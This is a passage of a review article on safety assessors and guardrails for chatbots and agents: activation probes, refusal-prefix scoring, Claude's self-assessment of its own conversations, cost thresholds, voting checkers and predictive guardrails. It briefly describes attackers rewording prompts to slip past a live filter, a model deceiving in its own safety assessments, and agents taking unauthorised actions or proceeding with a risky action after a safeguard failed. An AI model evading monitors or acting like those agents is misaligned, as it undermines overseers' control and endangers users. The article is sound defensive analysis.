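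2. They keep the numbers to which the classifier gives the most weight.
3. They group numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replace each group with its average.
4. They combine the layers, giving more weight to those that predicted well on separate data, and train a small neural network to turn the result into a probability.

In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648, and the predictions were more accurate with the smaller set.

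Wang and colleagues compared ForeSight with other methods on five benchmarks and two chatbots. ForeSight had the highest F1 in nine of the ten comparisons. Latent Guard, which also reads internal activity, had the highest in the tenth, so no text-only method came first in any of them. The other methods included the three large models that had labelled the finished replies. Given only the prompt and the first ten tokens of each reply, all three scored below ForeSight in every comparison. They had all agreed on the labels, so their lower scores can't be due to disagreement with those labels.

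This is good evidence that the internal activity contains information not yet visible in the text. But unlike the three large models, ForeSight had learned from the chatbot's past replies. The only text classifier trained on the same records was RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. A company choosing between the two designs would most want to see a comparison with a large model trained on those records, which might have done much better.

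Wang and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects what the chatbot does. They shifted the chatbot's internal activity away from the pattern that ForeSight associates with harm and let it continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. A shift in a random direction also lowered the share, to 74.4%, so about half of the drop may have come just from disturbing the chatbot.

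ForeSight was much less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 72, compared with 64 to 83 when the training and test cases came from the same benchmark. The other trained methods did worse. ForeSight also needs access to the chatbot's internals, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

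### Measuring the inclination to refuse

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use the subject's output probabilities instead of its internal activity. When a chatbot has read a request, the software calculates how likely the chatbot would be to begin with each of several set phrases. Some are refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and others agree to help. The score is

s(x) = ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ_agr(x)

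Here ℓ_ref is the average log-probability per token of the refusing openings after request x, and ℓ_agr is the same average for the agreeing ones. If ℓ_ref is −1.2 and ℓ_agr is −2.0, the score is 0.8, so the chatbot leans towards refusing. The software flags a request as harmful if its score is above a threshold.

The method's performance depends heavily on the choice of openings. With handwritten openings, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.30, worse than chance. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that builds openings token by token and keeps those whose probabilities differ most between harmless and harmful requests. The program needs only a few dozen labelled requests, and it raised the AUROC to 0.84.

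Across eight chatbots, the average F1 on five datasets ranged from 78.6 to 86.1. The two best of nine external guards, Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard, both averaged 85.6. Because the chatbot has already processed the request to answer it, checking the openings adds only 3 to 15 milliseconds. A company could therefore get roughly the accuracy of a good guard model without running one.

But the datasets record whether each request is harmful, not whether the chatbot's reply would be. A high score means the chatbot is likely to refuse, so its reply will probably be safe anyway. The dangerous requests are the harmful ones that the chatbot is likely to answer, and these tend to get low scores. The method is therefore likely to miss the same requests that the chatbot fails to refuse, which makes it a weaker safeguard than an external guard with the same F1.

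Asking the chatbot directly whether a request is harmful can give a different result from Prefix Probing. The two methods performed similarly on Qwen2.5-72B, with an F1 of 84.9 for direct questions and 86.1 for Prefix Probing. On Qwen3-32B, direct questions scored 85.9 and Prefix Probing only 78.6. The openings used in Prefix Probing may have suited Qwen3 badly. It is also possible that the model can recognise some harmful requests that it isn't inclined to refuse, in which case asking it directly would detect requests that Prefix Probing misses.

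### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has used this kind of question on real traffic since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

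Self-assessment takes little extra computing power because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, it adds less than 2% to the cost of running Claude. A separate safety model has to read the whole conversation again, which can use almost a quarter of the computing power.

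According to the same report, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments based on Anthropic's full safety rules, and Claude learned to imitate them. Anthropic calculated the training penalty only on the assessments, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful requests. In a second stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude for using the right format, correctly identifying violations, their categories and refusals, and giving priority scores close to the stronger model's.

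At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so a harm the classifier overlooked doesn't count as a miss if Claude overlooks it too, and counts as a false positive if Claude flags it. If the classifier was also the model that wrote the training examples, the figures mostly show how well Claude learned to imitate it. 凤凰网 notes that Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that wrote those examples.

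A 1% false-positive rate is also high for a company with Anthropic's traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of flags would be correct. Anthropic therefore groups each day's flags by customer and sends reviewers the accounts with several serious ones. If errors were independent, an account with 100 harmless conversations a day would get one false flag a day on average, and five or more on only about 0.3% of days. But a customer whose harmless work looks suspicious, such as a security researcher, would get many more false flags. Administrators can add a note to the instruction saying what kind of work is authorised.

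How well a model assesses itself depends heavily on how capable it is. Among models of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate and the largest caught 96%. (It is unclear how this test relates to the 78% for Fable 5.) When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of these harms hardly fell. These results support the objection that a small external model may fail to understand what it is judging. They also suggest that a company with a weak chatbot should buy a guard instead of asking the chatbot to check itself.

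When Anthropic tested the method as a live filter, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which messages it blocked and keep rewording them until one got through. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where users can't see the result.

The strongest evidence for self-assessment is Zhang and colleagues' report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. Self-assessment must therefore make some different mistakes from Anthropic's separate classifiers, even though it uses the same weights as the model it checks. It has also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions that the user hadn't authorised. But a model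 that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also deceive them in its assessments.

Anthropic uses self-assessment as one of several safeguards and still relies on separate systems to block requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's launch announcement, which describes classifiers that stop Fable 5 from answering certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send those requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

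However, these layers all belong to Anthropic. O'Shei points out that a business that relies entirely on its provider's self-assessment has no independent check, and expects such businesses to add fixed limits that the model can't bypass. For example, a business could withhold the customer database password from an agent, which works whether or not anyone has predicted what the agent will do.

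## When does acting on an assessor's score make a system safer?

An assessor's score prevents harm only if it changes what a system does, and the best response depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a harmful reply through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a company should block any request with more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply. But acting on good forecasts doesn't always lead to good results. In a November 2026 study of AI agents, a guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be risky raised safety scores on digital tasks for all four models tested. On household tasks, it lowered the share of confirmed safe successes for three of the four.

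### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a chatbot's reply to a request will be harmful. C_block is the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss is the cost of letting a harmful reply through. Blocking costs (1 − p) × C_block on average, and allowing costs p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

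If C_miss is 99 times C_block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Among requests with a risk just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 that the company blocks are harmless. When a miss is this much worse than a wrong block, a good threshold can still produce many wrong flags.

The rule assumes that blocking a request prevents the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e, because attackers reword the request and try again, C_miss in the formula becomes e × C_miss. Anthropic's self-assessment, used as a live filter, cut attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, so e was about 0.32. With the same two costs, the threshold would rise to about 0.03, because each block prevents less harm but burdens legitimate users just as much.

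The rule also needs calibrated scores. Suppose blocking a harmless request costs 1, allowing a harmful one costs 99, and 1,000 requests each have a true risk of 2%. Blocking them all costs 980, while allowing them all costs 20 × 99 = 1,980. If the assessor scores these requests at 0.005, the company allows them and incurs the higher cost. If the true risk is instead 0.2% and the assessor scores them at 0.02, the company blocks them all, which costs 998 instead of the 198 it would cost to allow them. Most calibration tests would rate an assessor with errors of one or two percentage points as excellent, but errors of that size can reverse the decision when the threshold is 0.01.

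A company with an uncalibrated assessor could still try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. It would have to repeat the search whenever the costs or the traffic changed.

A guard that reports only 0 or 1 gives a company little room to adjust what it blocks. Suppose the assessor from the base-rate example, which catches 90% of unsafe cases and flags 1% of safe ones, is used where 1% of cases are unsafe. The flagged cases have an average risk of 48% and the others 0.1%. The company can block the flagged cases, everything or nothing, and it will make the same choice whether a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful block or 900 times as bad. Recalibration can replace the 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.48, but it can't separate a request with a 0.5% risk from one with a 2% risk. Reasoning guards that put nearly all their scores at 0 or 1 have almost the same limitation.

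### What to do with a high score

As alternatives to blocking a request, *PredictaBoard*, a predictability benchmark, mentions redirecting it to a more reliable system or having a person supervise. If the subject system has already replied, the software can discard the reply and generate another.

| Response | Cost to the operator | Delay | Effect on a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Almost none | None | Gets no answer |
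| Regenerate | Another reply and another check | Seconds | Usually gets an answer |
| Use a stronger model | One run of a more expensive model | Seconds | Usually gets an answer |
| Ask a person | Several minutes of paid work | Minutes to days | Has to wait, and a stranger reads the request |

Once a person can review cases, the company needs two thresholds. Suppose a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 99 and a review as 0.2, and the reviewer is always right. Review has a lower expected loss than allowing the request if p is above 0.2 / 99, or about 0.002, and a lower expected loss than blocking it if p is below 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A request with a 5% risk, which the simple rule would block, now goes to the reviewer. If a review counted as a loss of more than 0.99, it would never be worthwhile.

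But reviewers' time is limited. If 3% of 100,000 daily requests fall between the two thresholds and each review takes two minutes, the company needs 100 hours of reviewing a day. In a guide, the file-processing company Transloadit recommends separate thresholds for allowing, reviewing and restricting, and warns that a wide review band lengthens the queue. Calibration also helps with planning. UniGuard's share of automatic decisions, for example, stayed close to the target on new data.

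Harsher responses require higher thresholds because applying them wrongly does more harm. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child abuse material, OpenAI's new policy is to warn the user, remove the conversation and suspend the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If wrongly suspending someone did 50 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one request, and a miss still did 99 times as much, the threshold for suspension would be 50 / (50 + 99), or about 0.34. A company could then refuse a request with a score of 0.01 without suspending the account.

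### An operating point in live use

The warnings were part of a release in November 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a model card (a document about a model's design and performance) for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It was the first model card for a classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST develops free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release.

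OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times (1 / 0.52) as likely to be correct.

At this operating point, the new classifier's only improvement is that it raises fewer false alarms. If a company instead lowered the threshold until the new classifier flagged as many images as the old one, it would probably find more abuse. Fewer flags are particularly valuable in this field because reviewing such images can harm the reviewer's mental health.

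The comparison gives only a ratio, and a ratio of 1.9 could mean that precision rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. Newsroom America reports results from two companies that tested the classifier. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. The second result isn't necessarily worse, because it doesn't appear to be limited to high-confidence flags, the two companies may have very different shares of abusive images, and a reviewer may confirm a violation without banning anyone. According to ROOST, the model card explains why precision can be very different on real traffic and on a test set. OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the US centre for missing and exploited children, so a person should see the flags before anyone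 is reported.

A single threshold can also protect some people less than others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed them 2.5 to 4 times as often. If the scores for these images understate the risk, recalibrating them separately would help. If the classifier has trouble telling abusive from harmless images in this group, a lower threshold would catch more abuse but raise more false alarms, and only better training would fix the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that other child-safety classifiers have similar gaps, but the developers of those classifiers haven't published the figures.

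### Two checks that miss the same cases

Operators often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of unsafe cases and the errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If each check misses 10% of unsafe cases (m = 0.10) and ρ = 0.5, 5.5% of unsafe cases get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. High correlations are plausible, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to make the same mistakes.

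The second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of safe requests and the software blocks whatever either one flags, it blocks up to 2% of safe requests. In the worst case, the checks miss the same attacks but raise different false alarms, so the software blocks twice as many safe requests as it would with one check and stops no more attacks.

Developers can avoid guessing the correlation by testing the checks together. OpenAI does this for its image generators, running a fixed set of adversarial prompts and counting how often the system shows an unsafe image. The count depends on automated labels, which OpenAI acknowledges may contain errors.

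### Voting and regenerating

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have one language model write a reply and n copies of a checker model each vote on it. The copies can disagree because their output is partly random. If at least k approve, the user sees the reply. Otherwise the software discards it, and the first model writes a new one.

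If each checker approves a given reply with probability a, the reply passes with probability

P(a) = Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of replies that are bad, and let a_b and a_g be the approval rates for bad and good replies. A newly written reply passes with probability

A = b × P(a_b) + (1 − b) × P(a_g)

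The share of approved replies that are bad is b × P(a_b) / A. If one check takes c times as much compute as writing a reply, each approved reply takes, on average, (1 + nc) / A times as much compute as writing one reply.

Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks with older models. In the first, after GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, a user insisted on a wrong answer. In the second, GPT-3.5 was a customer-service chatbot that had to keep a password secret from an attacker. The table shows the share of bad replies for each of six checkers.

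| | Wrong answer | Password revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted, if all bad replies are equally easy to catch | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted, if some are harder to catch | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Observed in 1,000 approved replies | 15.6% | 3.2% |

(Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals, but their formulas give the predictions in the second row only with three.)

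The first task cost 6.6 times as much as running the chatbot without checkers. The second cost about 11 times as much, based on the published price of a check.

The simple formula is too optimistic because some bad replies fool the checkers more often than others. Suppose each checker approves half of the bad replies 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. If all six checkers must approve, the simple formula gives a bad reply a 0.07% chance of passing. The true figure is 0.78%, about ten times as high, and nearly all the bad replies that pass come from the half that each checker approves 50% of the time. The password test shows the same effect. The checkers let through 32 of 168 leaks, or 19%, while the simple formula implied about 8%.

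In theory, adding checkers reduces failures quickly. Watts and Sokol calculate that, allowing for these differences, reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked reply in the first task and 160 times as much in the second. But they based these calculations on samples of 50 to 100 replies, which are too small to reveal rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is bad in a way that every checker approves, adding checkers won't push the failure rate much below 0.1%. The proof requires that some safe reply gets more approval than any unsafe one, and Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can guarantee this.

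Regeneration adds a risk because the software keeps trying until a reply passes. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes the system leak the password 99% of the time, and the checkers are as good as the simple formula assumes for the password task. The software would then approve a reply after 11 attempts on average, and about 89% of approved replies would be leaks. If it refused the request after three failed attempts, the attacker would get the password about 22% of the time. Regeneration therefore works best for occasional mistakes, and needs a limit on attempts when the prompt itself causes the problem.

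### Agents that receive forecasts

An agent's action may look harmless but cause trouble several steps later, so some guardrails forecast an action's consequences before the agent carries it out. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology, tests whether this helps.

They used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench contains household tasks with safety rules, such as turning off a fan before cleaning it. In both, a language model called a world model predicted the consequences of the agent's proposed action. The researchers compared three arrangements:

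- **No forecasts:** the agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional forecasts:** the agent may ask the world model about an action and then do as it likes.
- **Enforced forecasts:** the software checks each eligible action, blocks those that the world model considers too risky, and asks the agent for a revised action, which it checks again.

The environments' own permission rules applied in all three. The table gives a safety score from 0 to 100 for the digital tasks and, for the household tasks, the percentage of runs that the checks confirmed as both successful and safe.

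| Agent | Digital, none | Digital, optional | Digital, enforced | Household, none | Household, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

On digital tasks, enforcement helped every agent, a better result than the study's title suggests. But it also lowered GLM's task-completion score from 85.7 to 77.3 and GPT-5.6-Terra's from 89.8 to 85.2. The household results are less clear, because GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success falls with enforcement when all runs are counted but rises slightly when runs whose safety the checks couldn't determine are left out.

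On digital work, enforcement used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without forecasts, and on household work it used 3.2 times as many.

Optional forecasts did little for safety. Agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and at most 16% of the household ones. On digital tasks, they changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of turning an unsafe action into a safe one was between 0% and 20%. With Qwen as the agent and a different model, either Gemini or DeepSeek, as the world model, optional forecasts lowered the safety score by about five or six points, while enforced ones raised it by about three or four.

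### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs. Each model received the history and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a specific later one would break a rule. Predictions extended up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks.

Several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when most actions are safe. If 95 of 100 actions are safe, a model that never warns is 95% accurate. When predicting risks beyond the current action, several models detected a much smaller share of them and were worse at naming the rule the agent would break, even where their accuracy did not fall much. The decline wasn't steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a comparatively stable detection rate.

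Part of this difficulty comes from the test. To predict a violation four actions ahead, the model has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime. The researchers scored its prediction only against what the agent actually did, so a warning about a danger that the agent happened to avoid counted as a false alarm.

### Why better forecasts may not be enough

To test whether agents used the content of the forecasts, the researchers replaced the world model's explanations with irrelevant text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace. With the irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score on digital tasks was 3.5 points higher than with genuine explanations, and its task-completion score was 10.5 points lower.

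The study concludes that safety gains can survive corrupted forecasts. This holds for corrupted explanations, but the software in this test kept the world model's original judgement of whether an action was risky, so it could still block the right actions. The result suggests that most of the benefit came from blocking and the explanations mainly helped the agent finish its work.

In another test, the researchers reversed the judgements too, so that the software blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, the highest reported for Qwen, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a measure of completed work.

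The researchers then replaced the forecasts with actual results, which the software got by running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 it got with ordinary forecasts. Knowing exactly what the next action would do didn't prevent later violations, partly because each sandbox test covered only one action.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* calls this mismatch a prediction-to-action gap. A forecast has to be right, and the agent then has to use it properly in later decisions. The agents' written reasoning shows how they can misuse a forecast. One agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish a document, and did so without checking further. Another, in a water-pouring task, tried a precaution the world model had suggested, found it was impossible,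 and went ahead with the risky action anyway. These single cases don't show how often such failures happen.

### Over-reliance

People may also stop checking outputs that get a low risk score, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 harmful mistakes and careful users catch half of them, so 50 do damage. If the company adds an assessor and users stop checking, the system becomes safer only if the assessor catches more than 50 of the mistakes. If it catches 40, then 60 do damage, which is 10 more than before the assessor was added.

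*PredictaBoard* raises this objection to its own approach and replies that good design and user education can reduce over-reliance, and that the benefits of assessors outweigh it. It gives no measurements to support this. Whether the reply holds depends on how much people checked before and how much less they check with an assessor. A company can find out only by comparing the total harm with and without the assessor. Showing users fewer reassuring scores might help. If the assessor runs in the background and passes only doubtful cases to a reviewer, users have less reason to relax, although the reviewers may still come to trust it too much.

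### Can anyone measure how strong a guardrail is?

A more basic objection from safety engineers is that a learned guardrail can't be rated the way a highway barrier can. Engineers can crash cars into a steel barrier and state what weight and speed it will stop, but a learned guardrail's detection rate depends on which attacks the testers tried. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on AI guardrails, asks whether the idea of guardrails is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

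To show with 95% confidence that a guard misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, testers would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks without a single miss. The result would apply to future attacks only if they resembled those in the test, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different. Even without attackers adapting in this way, PromptGuard caught far fewer attacks in other researchers' data than its developers had reported.

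One reply is that the safety argument doesn't have to depend on the guard alone. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, proposes a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) for the whole system, including its social and ethical setting. Weak evidence about the guard matters less if other parts of the system limit the harm. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* recommends repeatedly revising the argument and building causal models of the system and its environment, which would help engineers check whether their safety requirements are complete. It accepts that some uncertainty will remain.

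The objection is strong when a company uses a guard's test results to justify a dangerous deployment. It is much weaker when a company adds a guard to a system that would run anyway, since a guard of unknown strength may still stop some harm. The two cases are easy to confuse. A company might add a guard to an agent as an extra precaution and, after a few months without incident, let the agent issue refunds without approval because the guard is there.
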